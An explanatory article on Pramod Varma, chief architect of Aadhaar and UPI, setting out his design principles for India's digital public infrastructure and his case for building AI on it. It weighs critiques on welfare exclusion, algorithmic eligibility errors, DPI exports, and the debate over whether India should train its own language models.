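# Pramod Varma on building AI on India's digital public infrastructure

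## Varma's career and the design rules behind Aadhaar and UPI

Pramod Varma is an Indian software architect. He was chief architect of Aadhaar, India's biometric digital identity system, and of the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the instant payment system that India launched in 2016. He argues that public systems that anyone can build on put a country in a strong position to spread AI through its whole population. He made this case at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, in a speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Dr. Pramod Varma* (2026). He said that language models are only one part of AI, though much of the talk about AI was about building a big national one. He said India already had AI's two biggest ingredients: public systems that any program can call on, and a trail of verifiable data from the billion people who use them.

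### From supply-chain software to public systems

Varma grew up in a small town in Kerala and spoke no English until his late teens, he recalled on the Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing podcast episode *Pramod Varma... on digital architecture and creating hope*. He told the summit that he did a master's degree in AI in 1989, but didn't make clear whether he began or finished it that year. He also holds a doctorate in computer science and a second master's in applied mathematics, according to a Linux Foundation speaker biography, and he spent nearly two decades in private-sector technology in the United States and India. The Org's *Pramod Varma* lists him as vice president of research and chief technology architect at one employer, Sterling Commerce.

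On *Innovators Playground*, a podcast from NPCI, the company that runs UPI, Varma described a supply-chain system from 1998 that his firm sold purely as a set of about a thousand APIs. An API is a defined way for one program to request data or an action from another. Customers built what they needed from these APIs, and Varma later used the same approach in his government work.

Varma left commercial work in 2009 and volunteered for Aadhaar, the national identity project. By his account, only 17% of Indians then had access to a bank account, and a fifth or fewer had an identity document that worked across the country. In 2014 he was designing three more systems: UPI, eSign (legally valid digital signatures) and DigiLocker (a digital wallet for official documents). Together with Aadhaar, these systems are known as India Stack. The Linux Foundation also credits him as chief architect of the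 Account Aggregator network, through which people share their financial records, and of the Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC), which connects small sellers with buyers.

Varma is co-founder and chief architect of Networks for Humanity, an international group of labs that builds shared infrastructure for exchanging assets, and the Agentic AI Confluence, a 2026 conference, introduced him that way. He is also co-chair of the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure (CDPI), which advises countries on systems like India's, according to his 2025 slide deck *The Future of DPI* and IIIT Bangalore, the university that hosts the centre. He has most likely left his post as chief technology officer of EkStep, an Indian non-profit foundation that works on education technology and open AI. IIIT Bangalore and the Computer History Museum's *Pramod Varma*, both undated, still list him in that job,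 but The Org lists it as a past position and the 2025 and 2026 biographies omit it.

### What digital public infrastructure is

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems and open standards for identity, payments and data exchange, on which public bodies and companies build services. Varma likes to compare it to roads and railways. In his September 2023 slides, *Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) Thinking*, he argued that if a government builds everything itself, citizens get a single provider and slow innovation, and that if private firms build everything, their products don't work together and competition suffers. Under the DPI approach, the shared layer stays thin, and both government and business build services on it.

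The G20 leaders adopted a similar definition of DPI in New Delhi in 2023, describing it as systems that public and private actors build on open standards to deliver services to a whole society. Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026), in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home*, point out that no Indian statute defines DPI or specifies which safeguards come with it.

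The example of a market trader with no bank account or Aadhaar number makes it easier to see what the shared layer does.

She starts at an enrolment desk. The operator records her name, address, gender and date of birth, and optionally her phone number and email address, then captures her biometrics. The desk's software encrypts the data and sends it to a central repository at the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the agency in charge of Aadhaar. The repository's software compares her biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled, so that nobody gets two identities, and UIDAI issues her a number.

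Next she goes to a bank, which by law must verify who its customers are. She gives her number and puts a finger on a reader, which signs and encrypts the print so that a thief can't record it and play it back. UIDAI checks the print against its stored copy and sends the bank a signed reply. It doesn't release her biometrics and, according to *India Stack*, a 2019 article that Varma co-wrote, built no function for doing so. UIDAI also doesn't record why the bank asked. The bank opens the account and keeps the balance and transaction history on its own computers. Varma says a check of this kind costs about 10 cents, compared with $25 for the paper version, and at $25 no bank wanted a customer with ten dollars to deposit.

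Critics faulted Aadhaar's privacy in its early years, and UIDAI has since added ways for people to reveal less information. The trader can give the bank a temporary virtual ID instead of her Aadhaar number. She can also give it a digitally signed file or QR code, which the bank can verify without contacting UIDAI.

Now she wants to pay a supplier. She installs a payment app, which needn't be her bank's because UPI separates the app from the account. The app's provider gives her a payment address of the form name@entity, which stands in for her account number. She scans the supplier's QR code, enters an amount and approves the payment. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a bank-owned company, finds the account linked to the supplier's address. Within seconds, her bank takes the money out of her account and the supplier's bank adds it to the supplier's. One account can have several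 addresses, so she could give one to customers and another to her family.

The balances stay at the two banks throughout. Dilip Asbe of NPCI told Varma on the podcast that UPI stores no data centrally, apart from a directory linking phone numbers to accounts and some translation keys. Varma agreed: "They're all on the edges." This is plausible for account details, but NPCI must still see some payment data, since it routes every payment and publishes the monthly totals.

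People without smartphones can pay with a basic phone, or with a fingerprint at an agent's terminal. Varma puts fingerprint payments at 120 to 150 million a month. Critics have long warned that failed fingerprint checks exclude some people.

Aadhaar has nearly 1.4 billion enrolments, and institutions use it to verify people about 100 million times a day, as Business Today's *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access* (2026) reported in September. DigiLocker holds more than 9 billion documents for over 700 million users, according to IT ministry figures in ANI's *Digital India 2.0* (2026).

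UPI began with a pilot among 21 banks in April 2016, and by July 2026 it connected 741, according to the Press Information Bureau's *UPI* (2026). In November 2026 it carried 24.72 billion transactions, or about 824 million a day, according to NPCI figures in IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). The article Varma co-wrote in 2019 gave roughly that daily figure as the total for a month. Most of the payments are small. In the first half of 2026 UPI accounted for 86.7% of India's payment transactions but only 9.6% of their value, and the average November payment works out at about 1,260 rupees.

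### The design rules

Varma assumes that an architect can't predict the future and will get the design wrong. To make mistakes easy to fix, he splits any complex system into many small parts that engineers can replace one at a time. When the Aadhaar team started in 2009, it had to generate random numbers, match names and addresses, match biometrics and send cards to people's homes. The team made each of these a separate piece because nobody knew which would need rewriting. He compares this to a car, whose driver can replace a flat tyre without retesting the whole vehicle. When every part of a software system depends on every other part, teams have to retest more or less all of it after a change.

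Small parts are replaceable only if they connect in a fixed and simple way, which is why the systems use APIs. A developer can rewrite the code behind an API as long as the requests and replies keep the same format. For UPI, NPCI defined standard messages for sending and requesting money, so a start-up building a payment app can write to one set of APIs and doesn't have to strike a deal with every bank. Varma also pushed for asynchronous calls, which let a computer keep working while it waits for a reply, so that a slow bank delays its own customers and not the whole network.

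His rule about failure follows from the same pessimism. Discs crash and machines burn, he says, so an architect should plan how a system will recover instead of trying to make it failure-proof. Asbe, who came from traditional banking, remembered this as the advice that most simplified UPI. NPCI's engineers had wanted to protect every payment in progress. Varma told them to let those payments fail if something broke, and to make sure the next one went through. Users sometimes have to try again as a result, but one fault doesn't stop payments across the country.

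Varma also puts published specifications ahead of code. He says the internet and mobile telephony spread because anyone could read the rules for connecting and build to them. Such rules are called open protocols, and they let independently run systems work together, as email standards do. UPI's specification did this for banks and payment apps. Varma states his test for the result in both his 2023 and 2025 slides: "If it can't be reused by others, it's not DPI!"

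Varma is flexible, though, about how a specification reaches the public. In his words, "Architecture is non-negotiable, but the implementation is negotiable." Somebody has to build a first working version, as the makers of the Mosaic browser did for the web, and it may have to start small. By his recollection, UPI began with a limit of 2,000 rupees and only payments between individuals, although the design already allowed for much more.

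The last rule is to keep data at the edges. In his 2023 slides, Varma states a preference for leaving data where it was first collected. UPI follows this rule closely, even for recurring payments, where Varma advised against storing the customer's standing permission centrally. The customer signs the permission cryptographically, and the system checks the signature when the permission comes back with the next payment.

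Aadhaar fits this rule less well. UIDAI has to search everyone's biometrics to tell whether a newcomer has already enrolled, so it keeps them in one central repository. Varma and his co-authors answer that Aadhaar's use is decentralised even though its enrolment data is not: the tax department, for instance, keeps its own register, and UIDAI doesn't know anyone's tax number. That answers the worry about one giant database, but it does less to answer *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look* (Banerjee, 2026), which objects to using a single permanent identifier as a common key across banking, telecoms, tax and welfare.

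### The mistake in UPI

Varma's sharpest criticism of UPI is that it broke his own rule about reuse. He told Asbe that money is just one form of economic asset. The steps UPI uses to authenticate a person, tie the account to a device, get approval and move something between parties would have worked for other things too. He believes the exact UPI protocol could have carried financial records for the Account Aggregator network, but in practice it couldn't "because we fused technology into an institution," along with that institution's operations and regulations. Because the protocol was tied to NPCI and payments law, his colleagues had to design a second system for data and then a third for commerce. With Beckn, the open protocol he co-created for buyers and sellers, he is trying to keep the technical rules separate from a network's operator and regulator.

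Rajkotwala and Jadhav object to the same arrangement because it gives a private company a regulator's power with little public accountability, whereas Varma's concern is duplicated engineering. NPCI sets UPI's rules and decides who may join, and it also promotes its own payment app, BHIM, which competes with other apps subject to those rules. In 2016, a committee commissioned by the finance ministry recommended that India separate running the infrastructure from regulating it, but India didn't do so.

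It is hard to say whether a looser UPI would have done as well. Varma gives NPCI much of the credit for UPI's success, because its staff fought the early opposition and spent day after day winning over the banks. A protocol with no strong owner might have been easier to reuse but slower to catch on. Still, by 2025 he was applying the lesson to DPI in general. In his slides that year, he wrote that building a separate system for each purpose and each country is "like building a new road for every new vehicle!"

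The same slides list four items that extend DPI thinking to AI: democratised compute (the processing power AI runs on), open data repositories, open source models, and "smaller use case first LLMs" (LLMs are large language models).

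## The case for AI on public digital systems, and the objections

Varma's summit keynote, on 20 February 2026, took about five minutes. Put in order, the argument in Digital Watch's transcript runs like this:

1. Over the last decade India gave a billion people an identity, a bank account, a way to pay and a way to sign without paper, which brought them into the formal economy.
2. These systems leave records that software can read and whose signatures it can check. So do India's systems for business: the goods and services tax produces billions of signed invoices, and electronic road tolls produce proof of transport.
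3. Every one of the systems has an API, so software can also act through it, by checking an identity, fetching a document or collecting a payment. The payments company PhonePe and the stockbrokers Zerodha and Groww built on these APIs.
4. AI depends on both, so it will spread faster, and do more, in a country that has DPI than in one that doesn't.

Varma told a story on Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing that shows how this could work. A roadside trader runs out of cash around the 20th of the month and borrows from a moneylender at 80%, 100% or even 200% interest. She doesn't go to a bank because she has no papers to show. Varma argues that her payment history and invoices could be those papers. An AI system could read them, assess a small loan for almost nothing and collect the repayments through UPI.

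The last step of the argument is the weakest, because many uses of AI don't require DPI. A farmer who asks a chatbot about a crop disease needs a phone and a model that can understand her, but not a signed invoice. DPI matters most where the software has to identify someone, check a claim or move money.

### The "10x or 50x" prediction

Varma then made what he called a bold prediction. In ten years, he said, countries that had put AI on top of DPI "would have done 10x or 50x better" than countries with no such infrastructure. He was talking about economic progress and growth but did not specify a measure.

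If he meant income, the numbers are far too high. A country that starts level with a stagnant neighbour would have to grow by about 26% a year to end the decade ten times richer, and by about 48% to end it fifty times richer. No large economy has come near such growth. If he meant growth rates, the lower figure is easy to reach and would be little evidence for DPI. A country growing by 5% a year does "10x better" than one growing by 0.5%, and many countries have managed 5% without DPI.

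He offered no data for the prediction. The closest he came in the speech was the number of Indian start-ups, which rose from 1,000 in 2016 to 100,000 now and which he expects to reach a million by 2035. He thinks entrepreneurs spread DPI and will spread AI the same way. But cheap smartphones and mobile data also arrived in those years, and the number of companies is a poor measure of what they added to the economy.

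Anyone testing the claim would have to settle on the measure and the list of countries before the results come in, and separate the effect of DPI from that of the competent government needed to build it. Because the claim is about combining AI with DPI, they would need to check whether AI adds more in places with DPI than in similar places without it. Comparing sectors within India would be a start. Varma says finance advanced quickly while health care lagged, even though India had built digital infrastructure for both, and he attributes the difference to how ready doctors and the rest of society were. This suggests that infrastructure explains only part of the gains.

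### Where the 47 years come from

Varma makes a better-documented claim about the past, that India would have needed five decades to get bank accounts to 80% of adults by the ordinary route. *The design of digital financial infrastructure* (D'Silva, Filková and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar figure of 47 years. The paper was published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks.

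Nobody had survey data for 2008, so they took the World Bank's figure for 2011 and worked backwards using the growth in ordinary bank accounts. This gave a starting point of 27% account ownership among adults. (Varma's figure for 2009 is 17%.) Next they fitted a line to data from 121 countries in 2011, on which a rise in income per head from $5,000 to $20,000 went with a rise in account ownership from 30% to almost 80%. They then assumed that India would move along this line as its income grew at the pace the International Monetary Fund had forecast in April 2008. On that basis India would have reached 80% in 2055, but it did so in 2017.

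The authors call this "one rough estimate". It is rough because it treats data from different countries at one point in time as if they showed one country's development over time, and because it relies on an old growth forecast. The authors also wrote the paper in extensive collaboration with members of iSPIRT, a volunteer group that promotes India Stack, after a conversation in the office of Nandan Nilekani, who led Aadhaar in its first years.

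More importantly, the comparison is with a country that relies on economic growth alone to increase account ownership. Any government that pushed hard to open accounts would look decades ahead of schedule on this method, with or without Aadhaar, and India's did push hard. In 2014 it launched Jan Dhan, a programme of basic accounts for anyone who could show identity details, and by December 2019 people had opened almost 380 million of them. It also paid subsidies straight into bank accounts, which gave people a reason to have one.

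Aadhaar probably did help Jan Dhan. D'Silva and colleagues cite an estimate that electronic checks could cut a bank's cost of verifying a customer from $15 to about 7 cents, which is close to Varma's own figures. So the speed-up looks real, but the credit belongs to the whole package, not to Aadhaar alone. That caveat has weakened as the claim has been repeated. In a G20 document quoted in The Week's *World Bank hails India's digital success story in G20 key document* (2023), the World Bank described a journey that could have taken "up to 47 years without DPIs", though it did credit Jan Dhan and mobile phones alongside Aadhaar.

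Varma himself says that a country can build the infrastructure and still find that people barely use the accounts they own.

### The people the checks shut out

The most serious objection to Varma's first premise is that the systems that reached a billion people have also excluded some of the poorest. The best evidence comes from food rations. India's public distribution system sells subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local dealers. Dealers used to steal a lot of it, and surveys from the 2000s put losses in the eastern state of Jharkhand at 80% to 85%.

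In 2016, Jharkhand began requiring ration cardholders to pass an Aadhaar biometric check, usually a fingerprint, when they collected their grain. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, tested this with a randomised trial across 132 blocks, which are subdivisions of a district. The checks were introduced first in 87 blocks, and the other 45 served as the comparison until they got the checks in May 2017. The economist Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and others discuss the results in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*. On their own, the checks didn't reduce theft, but they made rations harder to collect and cut some people off, especially among vulnerable groups.

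Drèze, Khera and two co-authors had found much the same in June 2017, when they surveyed 890 randomly chosen households in 32 Jharkhand villages. They called the result "pain without gain". Widows, old people and manual workers had the most trouble. The researchers argue that the checks brought no gain because they addressed the wrong problem. A fingerprint check stops a stranger from collecting someone else's grain, which was rare, since at most 3% of ration cards were fake, but it doesn't stop a dealer from handing over 20 kilos and keeping five. Losses had fallen to about 20% before the checks began, thanks to measures such as computerised records, public audits and telling people what they were owed, none of which excluded anyone.

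The two teams disagree about what happened next. In July 2017 the state started cutting deliveries to dealers who, according to the digital sales records, still had undistributed grain. Many had already sold it. Deliveries in the 87 blocks fell by about 38%, and cardholders bore roughly half of the cut over four months. In July alone an extra 1.6 million people, or 13% of those entitled, got nothing. The state dropped the policy within four months and brought it back in August 2018.

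Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost their rations at some point during the reforms. They argue that the policy could have worked without this harm if the state had first written off the dealers' old stocks. Drèze and colleagues answer that the fall in corruption was short-lived, that the evidence for it came from a before-and-after comparison rather than the randomised trial, and that the rest is speculation. They are right about the source of the evidence. We still don't know whether a gentler version would have worked, because the study ended before the 2018 restart.

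Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards in bulk, many because they weren't linked to an Aadhaar number, and called them fake. The same three economists checked a sample and found that close to 88% of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households, The Wire reported. Cards without an Aadhaar link tended to belong to poorer, less educated and lower-caste families, and the state hadn't told them. The objection is so hard to answer because a genuine household that fails a check looks the same in the data as a fraud the check has caught, so a government can count the benefits it wrongly withholds as savings.

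Officials have kept using such checks, on a larger scale. They now often take the form of e-KYC, an electronic identity check against Aadhaar:

- Maharashtra removed more than 9.2 million women from a welfare scheme, mainly for not completing e-KYC, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Denied state benefits* (2026).
- Officials planned to disable 15.8 million "inactive" ration cards from October 2026 and gave the holders three months to win them back through e-KYC, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026).
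- The national rural jobs scheme lost about 2.7 million workers from its lists in five weeks of late 2025, as e-KYC became compulsory. It had lost 1.5 million in the previous six months. These counts come from LibTech India's *MGNREGA Worker Deletions* (2025).

These are counts of deletions, and some of the people removed will have died, moved or stopped qualifying. Nobody has gone door to door to find out how many, as the economists did in Jharkhand. A senior official also told ThePrint that e-KYC had nothing to do with deletions from the jobs scheme, which states carry out routinely. Still, LibTech India (2026) found that some places had refused work to people who couldn't complete e-KYC or a face scan. It lists mundane causes: broken devices, poor connections, a lack of trained staff and workers who were away during the verification drive.

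### Varma's reply

Varma says he designed for people on the wrong side of the digital divide from the start. He estimates that 300 million Indians have no phone at all. When his team built Aadhaar, it could have put the identity in a phone wallet, as Europe is now doing, but that would have left out most of the country. Instead, people can carry a printed identity with a signed QR code that a verifier can check. They can also go to a terminal where someone helps them, or pay with a fingerprint. He also concedes that infrastructure is "only necessary condition and not sufficiency". He says a highway is no use to people who have no car or can't drive, and a digital system likewise needs awareness programmes and much else.

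This is a good answer about phones, but fingerprint payments don't help labourers whose fingerprints have worn away. People in Jharkhand had gone to the assisted terminal, but the reader hadn't recognised their fingerprints, or somebody had struck them off the list before they arrived.

The printed QR code could have helped if the state had told dealers to accept it whenever a fingerprint failed. A defender of Varma can therefore fairly say that the design offered an alternative and officials didn't use it. But the design also lets a government make food conditional on a fingerprint across a whole state, and nothing in it obliges anyone to offer the alternative. Drèze and colleagues also doubt the "necessary" half of his concession, because they think smart cards would have kept the sales records more simply and reliably.

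People lack a right to the fallback. In *Automating Exclusion*, Kishwar and Goyal (2026) want the law to guarantee benefits offline and give excluded people a remedy. They also want the state to publish how often its systems turn people away. The government has moved a little in this direction. In October 2026, the social justice ministry issued rules that let people keep their benefits without Aadhaar by showing other documents, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

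Two weeks later another minister took the opposite view, saying that Aadhaar was too easy to get and that welfare schemes should rely on biometrics and voter cards. He then clarified that voter cards would be required in addition to Aadhaar. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) points out that a revision of the electoral rolls had just removed about 130 million names. No formal order had appeared by 16 November, but if voter cards became compulsory, people without one could lose their rations even if they had Aadhaar.

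### When software decides who qualifies

A fingerprint check verifies a person's identity. Some states already use software for the harder task of determining whether a person is poor enough for welfare. Telangana's system, Samagra Vedika, began as a police tool for identifying criminals. It combines records on each person from many sources, including what they own, to judge whether they qualify (Amnesty International, 2024).

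The Pulitzer Center describes the case of a widow named Bee. Software misidentified her late husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, as Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car, and officials accepted the match. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and turned down 142,086 new applications without notice. Reporters found that several thousand of these decisions were wrong because of faulty data. The Supreme Court later told the state to check the cancelled cards in the field and said the state should have been more cautious, according to The News Minute. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) describes a similar failure in Haryana, where the state's family database listed living people as dead.

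Cases like Bee's expose a gap in Varma's argument about verifiable data. A digital signature on a car registration proves who issued it and that nobody has altered it, but not that the car's owner is Bee's husband. A conclusion can therefore be false even when every record behind it is authentic.

Varma's side can reasonably reply that software would mix up fewer people if every record carried an Aadhaar number, because it wouldn't have to guess from names. That would help, but it would require a single identifier across all databases, which is what Aadhaar's critics fear most. Clerks can also mistype numbers, and lawyers in the Telangana case blamed wrong Aadhaar entries for some of the cancellations.

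The bigger change is that people may not notice a mistake right away. Someone whose fingerprint fails knows at once and can try again or argue with the dealer, but someone whom an algorithm wrongly classes as a car owner may find out only when the food stops, and then has to prove that she doesn't own a car. Better AI may well make fewer of these mistakes. But even a 1% error rate would affect 8 million of the 800 million people who depend on rations, so a quick appeal to a human would matter as much as the model's accuracy.

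### Selling the model abroad

Varma wants other countries to get DPI faster than they could by following India's route. In *The Future of Digital Public Infrastructure*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, Varma, Matthan and colleagues (2024) say that a custom-built system like Aadhaar can take two or three years to reach a pilot, because a government must first hire consultants, write specifications, run tenders and choose vendors. They suggest selling DPI as a package instead. A country would pick a ready-made, open-source identity or payment system, ask certified suppliers for quotes, and install it on a public or private cloud that it controls. They believe a pilot could start three to six months after a ministry commits to a use.

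They mainly have small countries in mind. More than 75 jurisdictions have fewer than a million people, and many are short of engineers. A country using the package would give up some customisation, but could add its own features or move to a custom system later. In 2024 the package was still a "thought experiment", in their words, and the three to six months was a forecast. Three of the four authors had helped build India's systems and were advising other governments, as Varma also does through CDPI. By 2025 he was arguing that building country by country was too slow.

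The Indian government now exports DPI itself. By September 2026 it had signed DPI agreements with at least 24 countries, and in August it offered its open-source designs to the ten other members of the BRICS group, according to Rajkotwala and Jadhav. They object that India is exporting something it hasn't defined in its own law. Aadhaar has its own statute, but UPI, ONDC and Digi Yatra, which checks airport passengers by their faces, do not. Non-profit companies run these three systems with the state's backing, and India's freedom of information law doesn't cover those companies.

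Digi Yatra shows why independent checks matter. The government said that passengers' data was stored on their phones and shared only with the airports. In 2024, technical reporting alleged that the app was also sending data to cloud servers linked to the private firm that had built it. By then, millions of people had used the system. No law had required an independent check before launch, and the DPDP Act doesn't fill that gap, since it requires yearly audits and impact assessments only from organisations that the government designates.

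As safeguards, Varma and colleagues say in the Carnegie paper that anyone can inspect open-source code, and that countries should hire independent experts to audit what they install and bind suppliers by contract. But this advice isn't binding, and published code can't show what a supplier is actually running. A country that buys the package would have to write the audit requirement into its own law and find people to enforce it. The small states that stand to gain most from a ready-made system are the least likely to have those people.

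## Should India build large AI models or use existing ones?

India can train its own AI models, pay for access to American ones, or download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. Varma would start with existing models. In a 2024 interview, AIM's *India's UPI Moment in AI Will Be Driven by Usage, Not Production*, he said India would get its breakthrough in generative AI "through the usage of AI, more than the production of AI". He wasn't sure that another OpenAI would come out of India, and he thought the country would move faster by using existing models than by building something like GPT-4 from scratch.

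Varma still wished the Indian model builders Krutrim, Sarvam and SML well. Visits to Krutrim's chatbot had just fallen from 498,700 in April 2024 to 309,200 in June, but he thought it unfair to say that such companies were failing, because a business takes time. He also expects very large models and small specialised ones to coexist, and said "it's the wrong dream to believe we only need one API." One of his examples is a model that knows Indian law and can draft contracts in Indian languages.

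Nandan Nilekani was blunter in remarks that AIM quoted alongside the interview: "We are not in the arms race to build the next LLM." He said India should leave that to people with capital and focus on putting the technology into people's hands. Varma was only forecasting where the gains would come from, which leaves room for a company that wants to build its own models.

Varma's position on "sovereign AI", meaning AI under a country's own control, is less clear. The programme for the SYNAPSE 2025 conference suggests that he has argued for it. Digital Watch's summary of his 2026 keynote also lists a sovereign language model among his arguments, but in the transcript he mentions such models only to play them down. He does not call for an Indian rival to the biggest models in either the interview or the keynote.

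Varma could still favour sovereign AI in a looser sense. Takshashila's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get*, a policy essay written after the summit, defines the goal as a resilient technology ecosystem and the freedom to choose technology in India's interest. The essay recommends open-source models and wide use, which is close to his view.

### The case for building

Bhavish Aggarwal, who heads Krutrim, told an audience in 2024 that "India can do to AI what China did to manufacturing". He pointed to the country's developers, chip designers, data and IT services companies, but said this wouldn't happen by itself.

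Naveen Ashish, a computer scientist, and Jaijit Bhattacharya, who runs a policy research centre, respond directly to Nilekani in *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models* (Outlook Business). They argue that training a good model no longer takes a vast budget, that imported models will always fall short in India's many languages, and that a country needs its own models to keep control of sensitive data.

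Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up founded in 2023, makes a longer-term case for building models in India. Its co-founder Vivek Raghavan was Aadhaar's chief product manager and biometric architect, so people who built Aadhaar together disagree on this question. In Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment*, he said that India risked "technological colonisation" without its own AI capability. His co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, judges progress by how much Sarvam has learned for itself about building a competitive model. BharatGen, a consortium of Indian universities and research institutes, also wants to reduce dependence on foreign systems.

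The cost argument is only half convincing. Takshashila puts the government's IndiaAI Mission at about $1.2 billion over five years, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $91 billion on capital investment in 2025 alone. Ashish and Bhattacharya reply that better methods make up for money, and describe several:

- Sparse attention saves computation by comparing each word with only the most relevant other words, instead of with all of them.
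- Pruning removes parts of a trained model that add little.
- Distillation trains a small "student" model to copy the answers of a large "teacher".
- Q-LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, adapts a large model by training only a small set of parameters and storing the rest at low precision.

Sparse attention helps a team that is training a model from scratch. The other three methods start from a trained model, which can be someone else's. Varma recommends adapting foreign models, and these three make that cheaper.

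The argument from skills is stronger. Kumar argues that a team learns to train models by training them, and that it doesn't need the best model in the world to learn. Palit and Kaur also warn, in *India’s Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions* (2026), that models such as China's DeepSeek could displace India's low-cost services and erode its advantage in IT. They favour a middle course of open-source collaboration, public-private partnerships and gradual building of skills.

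### What Sarvam and BharatGen have released

At the February 2026 summit, Sarvam unveiled two models it had trained from scratch, Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B. The numbers are their sizes in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Business Today reported that they supported more than 22 Indian languages. A core group of about 15 people built the models, using 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips. BharatGen presented a 17-billion-parameter model for 22 Indian languages at the same event. The IndiaAI Mission had awarded BharatGen 9.89 billion rupees, nearly a tenth of the mission's budget.

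The government helped Sarvam in a different way. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that, according to Kumar, the mission gave about 20 start-ups a 40% discount on chip time by subsidizing the cloud companies that supplied it.

On 22 November 2026 Sarvam released a much better version of the larger model, Sarvam-105B-1711, with open weights. It uses only about 10.3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it is cheap to run, and a compressed version fits on a single Nvidia card with 96 GB of memory. Its average on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 for the February version to 73.9, and its score in Indian languages from 30.1 to 79.1, according to *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026). On the same eight tests, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averaged 74.0 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 66.3.

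These are the big companies' small, cheap models, and Sarvam places its model in the "Flash-Lite" class. Its advantage is price. Sarvam now charges a blended $0.15 per million tokens (word fragments), down from $0.44, and a comparison that Kanchwala cites put Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at $0.85. For a service that has to answer millions of people who can pay little, that difference matters more than a few points on a test, so Varma's programme could use Sarvam's model.

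The language scores complicate the claim that India needs home-grown models because foreign ones don't understand the country. The February model was also home-grown, and it scored 30.1. The model's size stayed the same, so the change by November probably came from further training, which a team could also give a downloaded foreign model. Kumar can fairly reply that his engineers knew how to do that training because they had built the first version.

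Sarvam now also makes tools for other developers. In July it announced a platform with 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models that companies can use to build their own, according to ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). In November it launched Prism, a model built on the 105B that returns decisions in 44 milliseconds, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time*. Its biggest plan is a model of more than a trillion parameters, which would take it much closer to the race Nilekani wanted India to stay out of. Sarvam intends to charge a fifth of what global rivals do for that model, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*.

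### How long a lead in models lasts

Whether India can wait for other people's models depends on how quickly the best ones become available to everyone, and Varma thinks this happens fast. When Dilip Asbe asked him on NPCI's podcast whether code was still intellectual property, he said an advantage in software lasts two or three years at best. He said ChatGPT's advantage lasted eight or nine months before Meta's open model Llama and others arrived. He thinks the lasting value comes from what a company does with the code.

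The dates fit if he meant Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT. But by the time open models came close to the original ChatGPT, the best closed model was the stronger GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

Recent estimates of the gap depend on what the tests measure:

- **General ability, December 2026.** Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score and looked up when a public closed model had first reached it. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.
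- **General ability, average since January 2026.** The research group Epoch AI finds a gap of four months on its own index.
- **Cybersecurity, October 2026.** The gap was six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI. The best open model there was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.
- **Public and private tests.** The undated *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind where the questions were public, and eight to ten months behind where they were secret.

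The last comparison is a reason to treat the shorter estimates as a minimum. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and some questions end up in the training data by accident. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

Varma is right that no single model stays ahead for long, but the closed developers have kept their lead by releasing new models. Open models aren't steadily closing the gap. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

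How much the delay matters depends on the job. A service that explains a pension form would work almost as well with a model three months behind the best. But a bank that relied on open models to find security flaws in its software could be half a year behind an attacker with access to the best closed model.

Short leads also support the case for building models in India. If followers can get within a few months of the leaders, building a good model is less hopeless than Nilekani's remark implies. But the companies that have come that close are mostly Chinese, and Sarvam is still competing with the leaders' cheapest models.

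### What openness leaves in foreign hands

An Indian hospital that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can run it on its own machines, keep patients' records in the country and go on using it even if relations with China break down, but it can't make the developer publish the next version. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their weights, Indian users would have to turn to American open models, which are about three months further behind by Raschka's figures.

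Sarvam also depends on models it didn't build. Its Token Factory service gives paying customers access to other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese ones (Bordoloi, 2026, *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*). Critics said the company had strayed from its purpose. Kumar answered that Sarvam had obtained the chips for this service without government help, and that many Indian companies need fast responses and need their data to stay in the country. This is a sensible business, and it looks a lot like following Varma's advice to use existing models.

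Building models in India removes only one kind of dependence on other countries. Sarvam trained on American chips, and Raghavan says of chips, "We are not in that race today," though he thinks that might change in about five years. India's public systems also rely on foreign technology. AIM reported in 2024 that DigiLocker and Co-WIN, the system behind India's 2.2 billion Covid vaccinations, were running on Amazon's cloud service.

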